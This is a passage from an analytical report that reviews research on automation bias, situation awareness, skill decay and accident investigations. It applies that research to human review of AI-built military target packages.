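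Lorenz and colleagues found the reverse in 2002 with almost the same simulated plant. Their most automated aid acted by itself unless the participant vetoed it, and people who had used it did better by hand after it failed. They had also spent more time checking its diagnoses. But the aid waited a fixed time for a veto, so participants gained nothing by agreeing quickly. In the later experiment, quick approval started the repair sooner. People with the most automated aid settled each fault in an average of 20.9 seconds, against about 28 seconds for the other two aids, although all three gave the same diagnosis. Manzey and colleagues consider the 2002 result hard to interpret because of this difference in time pressure and because of strong practice effects. It is still a reason to doubt that the degree of automation alone determines how carefully people check.

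### Catching a wrong diagnosis

The part of the experiment most like package review came near the end of the fourth block, when each aid gave a wrong diagnosis after diagnosing every earlier fault correctly. The experimenters had told participants that the aid was not perfect and that they should check each diagnosis before ordering a repair. Of the 42 students with an aid, 18 accepted the wrong diagnosis, while 13 of the 14 students without one identified the fault correctly.

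Of the people using the simplest aid, 43 percent accepted its wrong analysis, compared with 50 percent for the middle aid and 36 percent for the most automated one. With 14 people in each group, these differences are too small to mean anything. So a tool that only supplies an analysis and leaves every action to a person may mislead people as easily as one that does nearly everything. That matters for agents that build target packages, because they would leave the later decisions to people.

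The student participants opened about 93 percent of the readings they needed to verify a diagnosis. Of the 18 who accepted the wrong diagnosis, 11 had opened every reading that would have shown it was wrong. Students who caught the error slowed down when a reading didn't fit the diagnosis, while those who missed it spent no longer on each reading than they had when the aid was right.

Manzey and colleagues ran a second experiment to find out what the people who missed the error had seen. They gave 88 engineering students the most automated aid and stopped the simulation as soon as each student accepted or rejected a wrong diagnosis. They then asked which readings the student had opened and what those readings were.

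This time 11 students accepted the wrong diagnosis. Six of them had not opened all the readings they needed. The other five had opened them all, but four of these students could not correctly report what they had seen. Three said that the flow of nitrogen had been normal, as the aid's diagnosis implied, when the reading they had opened was much lower. Only one student knew that the evidence contradicted the aid and accepted the diagnosis anyway, and he could give no clear reason. Among the 77 who rejected the diagnosis, just four had trouble recalling the readings.

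Eleven people are too few to estimate reliably how common each kind of error is. But their answers show a problem that click logs would miss. A command could require its analysts to open every image behind a package, and its logs could confirm that they all did, even if some of them looked at the empty yard and later remembered seeing trucks there.

In the second experiment, half the students had seen the aid fail once at the start of the session. Of these 44, two accepted the later wrong diagnosis, compared with nine of the 44 who had not seen it fail. Those who had seen the early failure also opened 97 percent of the necessary readings, compared with 92 percent for the others. Their trust in the aid gradually rose again as it kept working, but they did not check less.

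A long run of correct diagnoses had less effect than the complacency explanation would suggest. Among students who had never seen a failure, six of 22 accepted the wrong diagnosis after five correct ones, and three of 22 did so after twenty. Manzey and colleagues had expected the longer run to make students less careful. In the first experiment, students did open fewer of the useful but inessential readings over time, but they kept opening the essential ones, which looks more like growing efficiency than carelessness. However, twenty correct diagnoses over two hours is a short record. An analyst might see two hundred clean packages in a month, with no experimenter nearby to remind her to check.

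The students also had two advantages that a reviewer may lack. They had all learned to diagnose faults by hand the day before, so they knew what a correct diagnosis required. In the critical test, the readings contradicted the aid's answer outright, whereas the newest image in the warehouse folder is only a hint that the workshop may have moved.

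## Pooled results and the dispute over professional operators

Most of these experiments are too small to be conclusive alone, and some contradict each other. In 2014 Linda Onnasch, Christopher Wickens, Huiyang Li and Dietrich Manzey looked for a common pattern with a meta-analysis, which statistically pooled 18 experiments that had each compared at least two degrees of automation. They were testing what Wickens calls the lumberjack effect, named for the idea that the tallest trees fall hardest. It predicts that the more of a task a machine does, the better the work goes while the machine is right and the worse it goes when the machine fails. If this holds in targeting, a command whose agents build whole packages should expect good packages on most days and unusually poor human judgment when the agents are wrong.

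### Pooling by rank

A meta-analysis usually averages effect sizes across studies, but few of the original papers reported them. Onnasch and her colleagues therefore used only the order of the results. Within each experiment, they ranked the conditions from least to most automated, starting with manual work, and then ranked the same conditions by how well people performed. Two conditions tied on performance unless the difference between them was statistically significant.

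Suppose an experimenter tests three versions of a package-building tool. Version A gathers sources, version B also writes the statements on function, and version C also recommends whether to nominate the target. The experimenter then switches the tool off and has everyone build a folder by hand. People who had used C do significantly worse than the other two groups, which don't differ. To get Kendall's tau, a measure of how well two rankings agree, she compares the versions in pairs:

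| Pair | More automated version | Folders built by hand afterward | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | B | No significant difference | 0 |
| A and C | C | C's users worse | −1 |
| B and C | C | C's users worse | −1 |

The scores add up to −2. All three pairs differ in automation and two differ in performance, so she divides by the square root of 3 × 2, about 2.45, to get a tau of −0.82. Tau would be −1 if every step up in automation had made people significantly worse, and +1 if every step had made them better. For each outcome, Onnasch and her colleagues averaged the taus from all the experiments that measured it and tested whether the average differed from zero in the direction they expected.

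Tau doesn't measure how large a difference is. It would be −0.82 whether the people who had used C were slightly slower or completely lost. A small experiment can also miss a real difference and record a tie. And if B's users had done best while the other two groups tied, tau would be zero, just as if automation had made no difference. That is a problem because Endsley had argued since the 1990s that intermediate levels of automation could be best.

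The ranking also works only when one system does at least as much as the other at every stage. It could not be used to compare agents that do all of the analysis and none of the choosing with a system like Maven, which does some of everything. None of the 18 experiments compared systems that differed in this way.

### What the 18 experiments add up to

| Outcome | Experiments | Rose with more automation | No clear trend | Fell with more automation | Average tau |
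|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | 16 | 12 | 3 | 1 | +0.51 |
| Return-to-manual performance | 9 | 1 | 3 | 5 | −0.34 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | 2 | 4 | 5 | −0.29 |
| Workload, as people rated it | 12 | 2 | 4 | 6 | −0.24 |

The benefit of automation is much clearer than its drawbacks. More automation improved routine performance in three-quarters of the experiments that measured it, while fewer than half of the experiments that measured situation awareness found a loss. The average effect on awareness was barely significant (p = 0.049) in a one-tailed test, which counts only evidence in the expected direction. A two-tailed test on the same figures would give a p-value of about 0.10. Onnasch and her colleagues advised caution about this result.

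Their measure of awareness also combines two kinds of evidence. In some experiments, people answered questions about the situation, as in Endsley's freeze technique. For others, the meta-analysis used errors of automation bias as indirect evidence of lost awareness. People can make those errors for other reasons, so a reviewer who approves the warehouse despite knowing that the yard looks empty would be counted as unaware. The assumption is still plausible, because in the second experiment by Manzey and colleagues, nearly all the students who accepted the wrong diagnosis had missed or misremembered the evidence against it.

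The first of those experiments enters the meta-analysis with a tau of −0.71 for awareness, the value the formula gives when people working by hand beat three aided groups that tie with one another. The figure probably reflects how many aided students accepted the wrong diagnosis. If so, it shows that having an aid mattered, but not whether a more automated aid did more harm than a simple one.

### The step from analysis to choice

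Onnasch and her colleagues thought that most of the harm came when automation moved from analyzing information to choosing the action. In the six experiments with conditions on both sides of that boundary, the average tau for return-to-manual performance was −0.90, compared with −0.34 overall. They attributed this to the generation effect, in which people who still choose the action themselves keep the knowledge they need to take over. They recommended that people keep some part in choosing and carrying out actions wherever recovery from a failure matters.

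The −0.90 rests on very little evidence, though the rule would be convenient for targeting, since a command could let agents do any amount of analysis as long as people still picked the targets. Judging by the paper's results table, only two of the six experiments measured return-to-manual performance: the space-capsule experiment with 56 students (−0.82) and a 2011 experiment by the same three researchers (−1.00). Their average is about −0.91, which matches the published figure apart from rounding. Two of those researchers, Onnasch and Manzey, also worked on the meta-analysis.

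The space-capsule experiment also does not clearly show that the damage begins when automation starts choosing actions. An aid that recommends repairs already chooses actions, yet only the students whose aid also carried out the repairs got worse. Their decline was also small, which a tau near −1 does not reflect because tau measures the order of results, not the size of the differences.

Limiting the machine to analysis would not protect anyone from a wrong analysis, since the aid that gave only a diagnosis also misled students. It is also hard to tell where analysis ends in a target folder, because picking the warehouse rules out the ice factory.

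### Licensed operators in a nuclear control room

Students took part in 14 of the 18 experiments, whereas a targeting analyst may have years of experience. Greg Jamieson of the University of Toronto and Gyrd Skraaning of Norway's Institute for Energy Technology thought this difference was decisive. In *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, they looked separately at the four experiments without students. Two tested military personnel, one air traffic controllers and one airline pilots. Three of the four measured situation awareness, and none of them found an effect. Only the air traffic control experiment measured return-to-manual performance, and it counted as showing no trend.

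Some of those zeros may reflect real differences that the experiments were too small to confirm. In Metzger and Parasuraman's study, air traffic controllers tended to do better without the aid when it was unreliable, but the difference was not significant (p = 0.14), so it counted as a tie in the ranking. One of the two military experiments had only six participants, and the other had three in each condition.

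Jamieson and Skraaning also had their own evidence from full-scope simulators, which reproduce a whole control room and the plant behind it. Their 2018 paper, *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling*, reanalyzed four studies, most of them from the Halden Reactor Project in Norway. In a 2009 study, automation took a simulated plant from a cold start to half power, and operators stepped in if something failed. The researchers searched scores, video, logs and interviews for moments when a crew had fallen out of the loop. They narrowed these down to 17 probable cases, had plant experts examine each one, and concluded that the expected decline in performance had not occurred.

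Jamieson and Skraaning found a more basic problem when they reanalyzed a 1998 study in which experts had sorted six realistic scenarios into high and low automation. They tried to check the sorting by counting the actions of the plant's automatic devices and measuring how long they lasted, but they could justify almost any classification depending on the formula they used. They suspected that nobody can separate the level of automation in a real plant from the work itself. A command would have the same problem if it tried to say how automated its targeting had become.

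The other two studies were about computerized procedures, which guide operators through a checklist and can carry out some of the steps. In the first, automation made routine work more efficient but had no effect on awareness, workload or the response to failures. This is weak evidence about professionals, because most of the participants were engineers who worked alone, and they didn't have to use the computerized procedures.

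The dispute is about the second study, which *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (Jamieson and Skraaning, 2020) reported in full. Eight licensed crews each worked by hand and with three increasingly automated versions of a procedure system. A crew spent about half an hour testing the plant's pressure relief system by opening and closing 16 pilot valves, one of which failed and left a relief valve stuck open. The crew could fix this by closing a separate block valve. Later a disturbance and then an automatic reactor shutdown set off the relief system again and exposed the same fault.

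More automation did not make the crews slower or worse at dealing with the valve, and it did not change their workload. Their situation awareness went up. But the more automated the procedures were, the worse the crews rated their cooperation with the automation and the more they reported feeling out of the loop.

### Whether the nuclear study was a fair test

Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues defended the meta-analysis in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* (DOA stands for degree of automation). They pointed out that a valve in the plant had failed, but the procedure system never did. They rejected the measure of awareness, thought eight crews might be too few to reveal a difference, and objected that the study had no measure of routine performance to compare with performance after a failure. They also thought the crews' own ratings, which fitted the lumberjack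 effect, deserved more weight.

The objection about the valve is serious because the lumberjack effect concerns people who have relied on a machine that then fails, and a working procedure system might well help a crew handle a broken valve. Jamieson and Skraaning themselves appear to have been unsure how to classify the event, since they counted the result as routine performance in 2018 and as failure performance in 2020. Endsley agreed with most of Wickens's objections when she joined the argument in 2024, but she disagreed with this one because she thought the stuck valve was typical of what goes wrong with automation in practice.

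Either kind of failure can affect a target folder. The aid itself has failed if the agents confuse the warehouse with the fish-packing plant. If they correctly report an image that no longer matches the building, the aid has worked and the fault is in the evidence, which is closer to the case of the stuck valve. But the open valve also stopped the automation, because the procedure system could not go on to the next step, whereas an old image would not stop an agent from finishing the folder.

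The measure of awareness is the weakest part of the study. After each scenario, operators rated how important various readings had been, and the researchers scored how often those ratings agreed with those of plant experts. Wickens and colleagues pointed out that an operator can know that a valve's state is important without knowing whether the valve is open or closed. Similarly, a reviewer may know that an image's date matters without knowing that the image is fourteen months old. Endsley added that operators answered at the end, when they might already have worked out what had happened. Jamieson and Skraaning replied that the same fault had kept coming back throughout the scenario, so the crews were not reconstructing one isolated event from memory. This reply addresses Endsley's objection better than Wickens's. Jamieson and Skraaning also complained, fairly, that the meta-analysis had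 counted plain errors as lost awareness, which left its defenders in a poor position to insist on strict measurement.

In another nuclear experiment, Tao compared paper, electronic and computer-based emergency procedures. With the most automated procedures, operators performed well with less workload, but their situation awareness fell. So the nuclear control room setting alone cannot explain why awareness rose in the Halden study.

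Low statistical power is now a weaker objection. *The Harder They Fall?* (2020), Jamieson and Skraaning's reply to Wickens, maintains their skeptical conclusions and adds data from two further scenarios. The effects on response time and task performance were still far from significant (p = 0.78 and 0.70). A large loss of performance in those crews therefore looks unlikely, at least for a fault of this kind.

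Endsley's other main argument was that automation can free attention and raise awareness when people have nothing else to do, but that the gain disappears when other duties compete for that attention. She believed that the crews had no such duties. Jamieson and Skraaning called this plainly wrong, because their operators had to watch for other deviations and deal with problems as they piled up. They also objected to her defense of the lumberjack effect as a matter of probability, which a few contrary studies could not refute. If the effect depends on competing tasks, displays and training, they answered, the theory's predictions should include those conditions. They are right about this, because a targeting command needs to know whether its own reviewers are at risk, and it cannot learn that from a tendency averaged over student experiments.

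David Kaber, who had run several of those experiments, took a position between the two camps. According to Jamieson and Skraaning, he accepted that the results were inconsistent and that existing models might not describe operators in complex systems. But he wanted to refine levels of automation rather than abandon them, because they were convenient and designers had nothing better. Jamieson and Skraaning replied that the lack of a good guide does not make a bad one useful. They cited several airlines that had written rigid levels of automation into their policies and then dropped them, because pilots combine autopilot functions in ways that do not form a single scale.

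### Drivers with partly automated cars

Studies of partly automated cars cover far more people. The car steers and controls its speed, but the driver must supervise it and be ready to take over, much like an operator watching a plant. *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement* (Vasta and Biondi, 2025) pooled 41 studies with 1,482 participants. Unlike the 2014 meta-analysis, it averaged effect sizes, measured in standard deviations, where 0.2 is conventionally small and 0.5 medium.

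They found no overall difference in mental workload between supervising the car and driving it (0.04, 95 percent confidence interval −0.08 to 0.15). But drivers looked away from the road more when the automation was on, by about 0.51 standard deviations, and tests showed no sign of publication bias in this result. Drivers also did more side tasks, such as texting, by 0.28 standard deviations. This increase is less certain because it came mainly from three groups of drivers in simulators, while the seven groups on real roads showed no significant increase, and there were signs of publication bias.

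The finding about attention fits the complacency explanation better than the idea that people look away because supervising is easier, since on average it was not easier. Drivers rated manual driving as the heavier load, by 0.58, only in studies that gave them a side task in both conditions. If reviewers behave like drivers, they may attend less to a folder that agents built even when reviewing it is as tiring as building one. Any reduction in workload would then be greatest for analysts with other duties.

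Vasta and Biondi did not pool responses to failures and compared only one degree of automation with none, so their results cannot show whether more automation makes failures worse, which is what Wickens and Jamieson disagree about. To settle that, researchers would have to give experienced crews a procedure system that is itself wrong and ask them during the scenario what state the plant is in. For now, the pooled experiments give good reason to expect that novices will recover badly when highly automated equipment fails. The Halden crews are a reason not to assume the same of trained staff, but their scores do not show that trained staff stay aware of the facts.

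## Evidence that unused skills decay

Most of the laboratory experiments lasted only hours or days, too short to show what happens when people stop doing part of their job for years. Bainbridge expected such people to lose skill. Researchers have since tested people who had relied on automation for weeks, months or most of a career, but a poor score can have several explanations.

Suppose a command switches off its agents for a week and asks three analysts to build the warehouse folder by hand. None of them notices that both informants heard the story from the same driver. The oldest analyst built folders for ten years and has spent the past three reviewing agents' work. She used to ask where every informant had got his story but no longer thinks to, so she has lost a skill. The second stopped building folders two months ago and is only out of practice, so he would be asking again by his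 third folder. The newest arrived after the agents did and never learned to ask, so she hasn't lost a skill.

To show that someone has lost a skill, a researcher has to know how well that person once did the task. Retesting the person after a little practice would show whether they were merely rusty. Finding out whether newcomers who learn with automation fail to acquire the skill requires comparing them with newcomers who learned without it. Few studies do more than one of these three things.

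### Flying by hand and thinking by hand

Airline pilots are a good group to study because many of them learned to fly by hand and then spent decades supervising computers. *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner, Geven and colleagues, 2014) tested 16 working Boeing 747-400 pilots in a flight simulator. The pilots had flown almost 18,000 hours on average, about three-quarters of that time in aircraft with a flight management computer, which tracks the plane's position and guides it along a stored route.

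The experimenters took away different parts of the automation. In one condition, pilots flew without the autopilot or the flight director, a display that shows which way to move the controls. Only two of the 16 pilots said they practiced this way even sometimes, but the group still flew well. On arrival at the airport, they strayed off course on one of 48 assignments and missed five of 48 altitudes, which was not significantly worse than with the autopilot.

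The pilots did much worse when they had to navigate by radio beacon without the flight management computer. Only one got through the arrival, the approach and an abandoned landing without a significant error. Seven misjudged the point at which they had to abandon the landing, and six then failed to fly the heading printed on their chart. Nearly all of them could tune the beacons and fly to them, so they still knew how the equipment worked. They made their more serious errors when they stopped checking the chart to work out where they were and what came next.

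The experimenters also secretly disabled the warnings and then made instruments fail. When the altimeter lagged, all 16 pilots remarked that something was wrong, but only 11 visibly checked the other altimeters in the cockpit. The other five all drifted from their assigned altitude. Similarly, an analyst reviewing a package could remark that a yard looks oddly empty but never open a second image to check.

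Casner and colleagues built on a 1971 experiment by Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer, who trained pilots to proficiency and tested them again after four months without flying. The pilots still controlled the aircraft surprisingly well, but their memory for procedures and their grasp of the aircraft's position had deteriorated significantly. This experiment is better evidence of skill loss than the 747 study because it compared each pilot's performance before and after the break, while the 747 study tested each pilot only once.

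Nobody knows how well the 747 pilots had navigated at their best. All 16 reported considerable early training with radio beacons, so lost skill is the most likely reason for their navigation errors. Lost skill is a less certain explanation for how they handled failed instruments, because three of them did not report considerable training in interpreting puzzling readings and may never have been good at it. Pilots who practiced instrument failures in their airline's training courses did no better than the others.

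Inattention could also explain some of the errors. Every two minutes or so, an experimenter asked the pilots whether they were thinking about the flight. Those who more often reported thinking about something else made more navigation errors (a correlation of 0.56). Casner and colleagues suggested that these pilots had fallen out of the habit of following the flight while the computer navigated, and had lost skill as a result. But their minds may have wandered only during the simulator session, which could cause errors even in pilots who had kept their skills.

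### Recent practice and long experience

Hand-flying skills can also decline without practice. Ebbatson and colleagues (2010) reported that how airline pilots handled the controls depended on how much they had flown very recently. In *Flying the Needles*, Haslbeck and Hoermann (2016) had 126 randomly selected airline pilots, both captains and first officers from short-haul and long-haul fleets, fly an instrument landing by hand without a flight director. Long-haul pilots strayed further from the ideal path than short-haul pilots, and recent practice predicted performance better than total flying experience or time since flight school.

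This appears to conflict with the 747 study because the two used different measures. Casner and colleagues counted only errors large enough to matter in operation, such as being more than 300 feet off an assigned altitude. Haslbeck and Hoermann averaged the pilots' deviations from the path, which also captures small losses of precision. Pilots can lose precision for years before they make an error as large as those Casner and colleagues counted.

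If recent flying matters more than experience, many long-haul pilots may be out of practice and could recover their skills after some flights by hand. Haslbeck and Hoermann did not test this. They also could not separate the effects of automation from those of flying rarely, because long-haul crews make only a few flights a month. The airlines had decided who flew which routes, so the two groups may also have differed in other ways.

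Pilots may not notice their own decline. In a simulator study published in 2008, Gillen found that airline pilots overrated their manual flying skill and flew below the standard for certification. A command that asks its analysts whether they could still build a package by hand should therefore not rely heavily on their answers.

### Planning a flight

Planning a flight is closer to an analyst's work than flying is, because the planner combines figures from several sources and the situation doesn't change while she thinks. Volz's (2018) master's thesis at Iowa State University, *Cognitive skill degradation*, began with interviews of six experienced pilots, who thought calculation and estimation would fade fastest. They preferred to let software do the exact sums but said a good pilot keeps a rough answer in mind so that she notices when the software's answer looks wrong. Several of the warehouse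 analyst's skills also involve estimation, such as judging from shadows whether a door is high enough for a truck.

Volz and Dorneich then taught 59 students with no flying experience to work out headings, speeds, distances and fuel with a circular slide rule. The students trained until they answered every question on a practice test correctly, then did five trials two weeks apart. Everyone used the slide rule in the first and last trials. In between, one group kept using it, one used software, and one alternated between the two. Forty-six students finished the study.

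| Group | Students | Correct in first trial | Correct in last trial | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slide rule throughout | 18 | 70% | 50% | −20 |
| Alternating | 12 | 83% | 47% | −36 |
| Software in between | 16 | 77% | 37% | −40 |

Performance fell significantly more among students who had used software than among those who had kept practicing (p = 0.045, a difference of 0.79 standard deviations). The software users also found the last trial harder work than the first, unlike the other groups. Solving the same kind of problem with software had evidently not maintained their skill.

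No group stayed away from the task for the eight weeks, so the experiment does not show that using software is worse for skill than doing nothing. The software users started seven points ahead of the slide-rule group, so chance may account for some of their steeper fall. By the last trial, the two groups were 13 points apart. Even the students who practiced by hand got worse, mostly between the first and second trials, and nobody told them which answers were wrong. They had probably never learned the method well, so their decline is weak evidence of how much skill an analyst with ten years' experience would lose.

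### Doctors who had become used to AI

Recent evidence about experts comes from medicine. During a colonoscopy, a doctor searches the lining of the large bowel with a camera, and AI software can mark possible growths on the screen. The usual measure of a doctor's skill is the adenoma detection rate, which is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma (a growth that can become cancerous).

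Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 doctors who had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. They worked at four Polish centers that introduced AI software for colonoscopy in late 2021. The centers then used the software on some days and not on others, so the researchers could compare examinations done without AI in the roughly three months before and after its introduction. The detection rate fell from 28.4 percent of 795 examinations to 22.4 percent of 648, a drop of 6 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

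The patients examined later were also slightly younger, which should lower the rate, and more of them were men, which should raise it. The drop remained after the researchers adjusted for age and sex. But they could not adjust for everything, and for more than a third of patients they did not know why the doctor had ordered the examination.

The workload changed even more. Poland suspended its national screening program in January 2022, and the centers used the freed capacity to take more patients from their waiting lists. They performed 1,382 examinations in the later period, counting those with and without AI, compared with 795 in the earlier one. The added patients may have had fewer adenomas, or busier doctors may have searched less carefully. Budzyń and colleagues had no record of how long the doctors took to withdraw the camera, which would have helped show whether they were hurrying.

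The examinations with AI are a further reason for doubt. Doctors found adenomas in 25.3 percent of them, also below the earlier rate of 28.4 percent, though that difference was not statistically significant. If the only change had been that doctors got worse at working without the software, their rate with it should have been at least as high as before. A change in the patients or the pace of work could explain a lower rate in both groups.

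Three months also seems a short time for doctors with an average of almost 28 years' experience to lose a skill. They may have got used to waiting for the software's marks and searched less actively on days without them. A few weeks without AI might reverse that habit. In a letter about the study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) suggested that doctors who can rely on the software shift their attention to other parts of the examination, such as exposing the whole bowel lining. In their view, this shift is harmful only if hospitals let doctors lose the skills they need when the software fails or misleads them. In their reply, Budzyń and colleagues called their work "hypothesis-generating".

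A longer study found no decline. Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (2025), in *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, followed one center for three years after it installed the detection software in half of its examination rooms. They compared 2,356 examinations with AI to 2,356 without it, matched so that the patients were similar. Detection without AI improved among doctors who were already good at finding adenomas and did not change significantly among the others. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial on the study, welcomes the result but notes that some of the researchers had developed the software. It also attributes the Polish drop mainly to less experienced doctors, which cannot be right in the usual sense of "less experienced" because all 19 doctors in the Polish study were veterans.

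Neither study randomly assigned doctors to work with or without AI for a long period. Together, they do not establish whether AI erodes experienced doctors' skill at all. The evidence of skill loss is stronger for the 747 pilots, who had gone years without practicing navigation by beacon, whereas the doctors in both studies still did some examinations without AI.

### Skills that never formed

The effect of AI on beginners is easier to test, because a researcher can randomly assign them to learn with or without it. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, did this with 52 programmers. All used Python regularly but did not know Trio, a Python library for programs that do several things at once. They had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks using Trio. Half had access to a chat assistant that could write the whole solution. Afterward, everyone took a quiz on Trio without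 AI.

The programmers who had used AI scored 50 percent on average, compared with 67 percent for those who had worked alone, according to a summary by Anthropic, the AI company where Tamkin works. The difference was 0.74 standard deviations (p = 0.01) and was largest on questions about finding errors in code. The AI users had finished about two minutes sooner, but this gain was not significant. The programmers without AI had run into more errors and had to fix them alone, and Shen and Tamkin thought this was how they had learned.

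Most of these people had several years' experience and could still program, so they were not losing a skill. They had produced working code with a tool but came away knowing less about it. Similarly, an officer who learns targeting by approving agents' packages could complete hundreds without learning to find the fault in one.

Among the AI users, the four who left all the coding to the assistant averaged 39 percent on the quiz, while the seven who asked it only conceptual questions averaged 65 percent, almost as much as the programmers without AI. These groups are very small and the participants chose their own approach, so the more curious programmers may have asked better questions.

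The trial has other weaknesses. Six programmers in the group without AI had earned full marks on a preliminary quiz about this style of programming, compared with three in the AI group, which may explain a little of the difference. The experimenters told everybody to work as fast as possible. They also gave the main quiz right after the tasks, so nobody knows whether the AI users would have caught up within a month. The assistant ran on GPT-4o, an old model by late 2026, and responded only when asked, whereas agents that do the whole job unasked would leave a beginner even less to work out.

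Other trials have produced mixed results. Fan (2026), in *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation*, separates the use of skills that people already have from the formation of new ones, and reviews the evidence on the second:

- Bastani and colleagues gave about a thousand high-school students a GPT-4 tutor for mathematics. Students whose tutor gave answers did 48 percent better in practice and 17 percent worse in a later exam without it. Students whose tutor gave hints did no worse in the exam than those who had practiced without AI.
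- Liu and colleagues, in trials with 1,222 people, found that AI help lowered later unaided performance by about 0.42 standard deviations, mostly among people who had asked for solutions.
- Contractor and Reyes found the opposite with 211 people. Access to an assistant raised unaided test scores by 0.27 standard deviations, and most of the gain was still there a week later. People who had asked for explanations gained most.

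In all of these trials, people who did more of the thinking themselves tended to learn more. Fan considers this a strong candidate explanation but not an established one, because the researchers controlled which tool people used, not how much they thought. The trial by Bastani and colleagues comes closest to controlling that, since its two tutors used the same model but differed in how much of the answer they gave. An agent that delivers a finished target package gives the analyst the whole answer.

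### The targeting skills most at risk

Very little of an analyst's work resembles hand-flying. Most of what the analyst did for the warehouse was closer to the tasks that people did badly in these studies, though the skill of placing a cursor on the corner of a building may last as long as the skill of handling a control stick.

| Task in the study | Result | Nearest task in targeting |
|---|---|---|
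| Keeping track of position and the next step (pilots) | Frequent errors without the computer | Keeping track of what the sources have established and what still needs checking |
| Comparing a suspect instrument with others (pilots) | Five of 16 did not check the other altimeters | Comparing the informants' reports and finding the shared driver |
| Calculating a route and its fuel (students) | Larger decline after using software | Working out distances and sizes, and noticing an implausible one |
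| Finding growths on a screen (doctors) | Decline in one study, none in another | Finding trucks in an image |
| Finding errors in code (programmers) | Lower scores after learning with AI | Finding the fault in a finished folder |

Analysts are only partly like the pilots, who had to navigate while the aircraft kept moving. An analyst who has forgotten a step can usually look it up. Reviewers also still read intelligence every day, so that skill should decay less than the pilots' skill with radio beacons. As in the space-capsule experiment, the greater risk is to skills they have stopped using, such as deciding where to look next for a candidate building.

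Veterans and officers trained after the change would probably go wrong in different ways. A veteran who has stopped comparing informants might need only a reminder or practice building a few folders by hand, whereas a newcomer may not know to compare them at all. They could score the same on a test and still need different training. Casner and colleagues' most reassuring result was that hand-flying skills last if pilots learned them well in the first place, but they similarly cautioned that their findings might no longer apply if future pilots got less of that early training.

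Newcomers could have an advantage because they would have no old habits to unlearn. They might also learn faster than their predecessors if they ask the agents to explain each choice, as the most successful learners in several trials did. But a junior officer who must approve forty packages before noon has little reason to ask for explanations.

Newcomers will still have taken a targeting course, but the course alone may not preserve their skills. The students in the flight-planning experiment had all scored full marks on their practice test, but eight weeks later those who had relied on software got almost two-thirds of the answers wrong.

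## Accident investigations in aviation and air defense

Unlike simulator experiments, accident investigations examine people doing their real jobs, where reacting too late can kill someone. Investigators often have recordings of what the machines did and what the crew said. But they mostly study events that ended badly, and they know the outcome before they begin. Air France 447, Asiana 214 and the Patriot missile batteries of 2003 are three of the best-documented cases of people misunderstanding what automation was doing or showing them, though other things also went wrong in each.

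### Air France 447

On May 31, 2009, an Airbus A330 left Rio de Janeiro for Paris with 228 people on board. Less than four hours later, over the Atlantic, ice crystals probably blocked the probes that measure airspeed, and the autopilot disconnected. The captain had gone to rest, leaving two copilots in the cockpit. Searchers raised the flight recorders from the seabed almost two years later. The *Final Report* (2012) by the BEA, the French accident investigation agency, uses them to reconstruct the flight's last minutes.

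| Time since the autopilot disconnected | Automation and instruments | Crew |
|---|---|---|
| 0 seconds | The automatic thrust also disconnects, and the displayed speeds become wrong | One copilot takes the controls and raises the nose |
| 11 seconds | The left speed display is still wrong | The other copilot says they have lost the speeds |
| About 25 seconds | The instruments show a climb | The other copilot notices and asks him to descend |
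| 46 seconds | A stall warning starts and sounds for 54 seconds | The first copilot applies full power and keeps raising the nose |
| 97 seconds | The captain returns, and the warning stops soon afterward | Nobody mentions a stall |
| 263 seconds | The plane hits the sea, still stalled | Nobody has identified the stall |

In a stall, the wings meet the air at too steep an angle to hold the plane up, and the pilot has to lower the nose. These copilots never understood that they were in a stall, although they had been paying attention. In the minutes before the failure, they had discussed the turbulence ahead, warned the cabin crew and changed course. The autopilot had worked properly until the probes froze, so they had not overlooked an earlier fault. They quickly noticed that they had lost the speed readings and that the plane was climbing, but did not work out what the two meant together.

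Ice made each speed display wrong for about a minute at most, so the faulty sensors explain only the beginning of the accident. The cockpit displays and warnings did more lasting harm. The pilots got no message that the speed measurements disagreed, and the flight director at times directed them to raise the nose. The stall warning also stopped whenever the measured speed fell below 60 knots, because the computers then rejected the readings that triggered it. When the copilot lowered the nose, as he should have, the warning came back. At least twice he responded by raising the nose again, which silenced it.

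Both copilots had practiced for unreliable airspeed in a simulator a few months earlier, but not at high altitude, and neither had trained to fly by hand at that height. They had practiced stalls only at low altitude, in exercises where they knew a stall was coming. This looks more like a skill they never learned than one they lost, though BEA also cites an internal Air France review that found that some long-haul or newly trained pilots flew poorly. They also had little time to respond, since the plane left the range of safe flight in less than a minute.

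These other causes explain the captain's confusion better than the copilots', because he arrived just as the warning stopped, while they heard it continuously for 54 seconds. Even so, BEA thought that the strain of flying by hand and another alarm, which sounded for most of the first 46 seconds, might have kept the copilots from taking in the warning.

A similar problem could occur in targeting. Suppose a command's software flags satellite images more than a year old but shows nothing if an image has no date. A reviewer would see the same blank space beside an undated image of the warehouse as beside one taken yesterday.

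### Asiana 214

On July 6, 2013, a Boeing 777 with working speed displays struck a seawall while landing at San Francisco. Three of its 291 passengers died, according to the US National Transportation Safety Board's *Descent Below Visual Glidepath and Impact With Seawall, Asiana Airlines Flight 214* (2014).

The plane was too high as it approached the runway, and the pilot flying it chose an autopilot mode he expected to bring it down faster. As the accident summary *B772, San Francisco CA USA, 2013* explains, the crew had already set the autopilot to 3,000 feet in case they had to abandon the landing. The plane was below that height, so it began to climb. The pilot disconnected the autopilot and pulled the throttles back to idle. This put the automatic throttle into "hold" mode, in which it no longer controlled the plane's speed. None of the three pilots in the cockpit noticed the change.

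Hold mode was meant as a convenience. Cox, who investigated the accident for the safety board, explains that pilots of older models had to disengage the automatic throttle before adjusting the thrust themselves. With hold mode, they can move the levers without disengaging it first.

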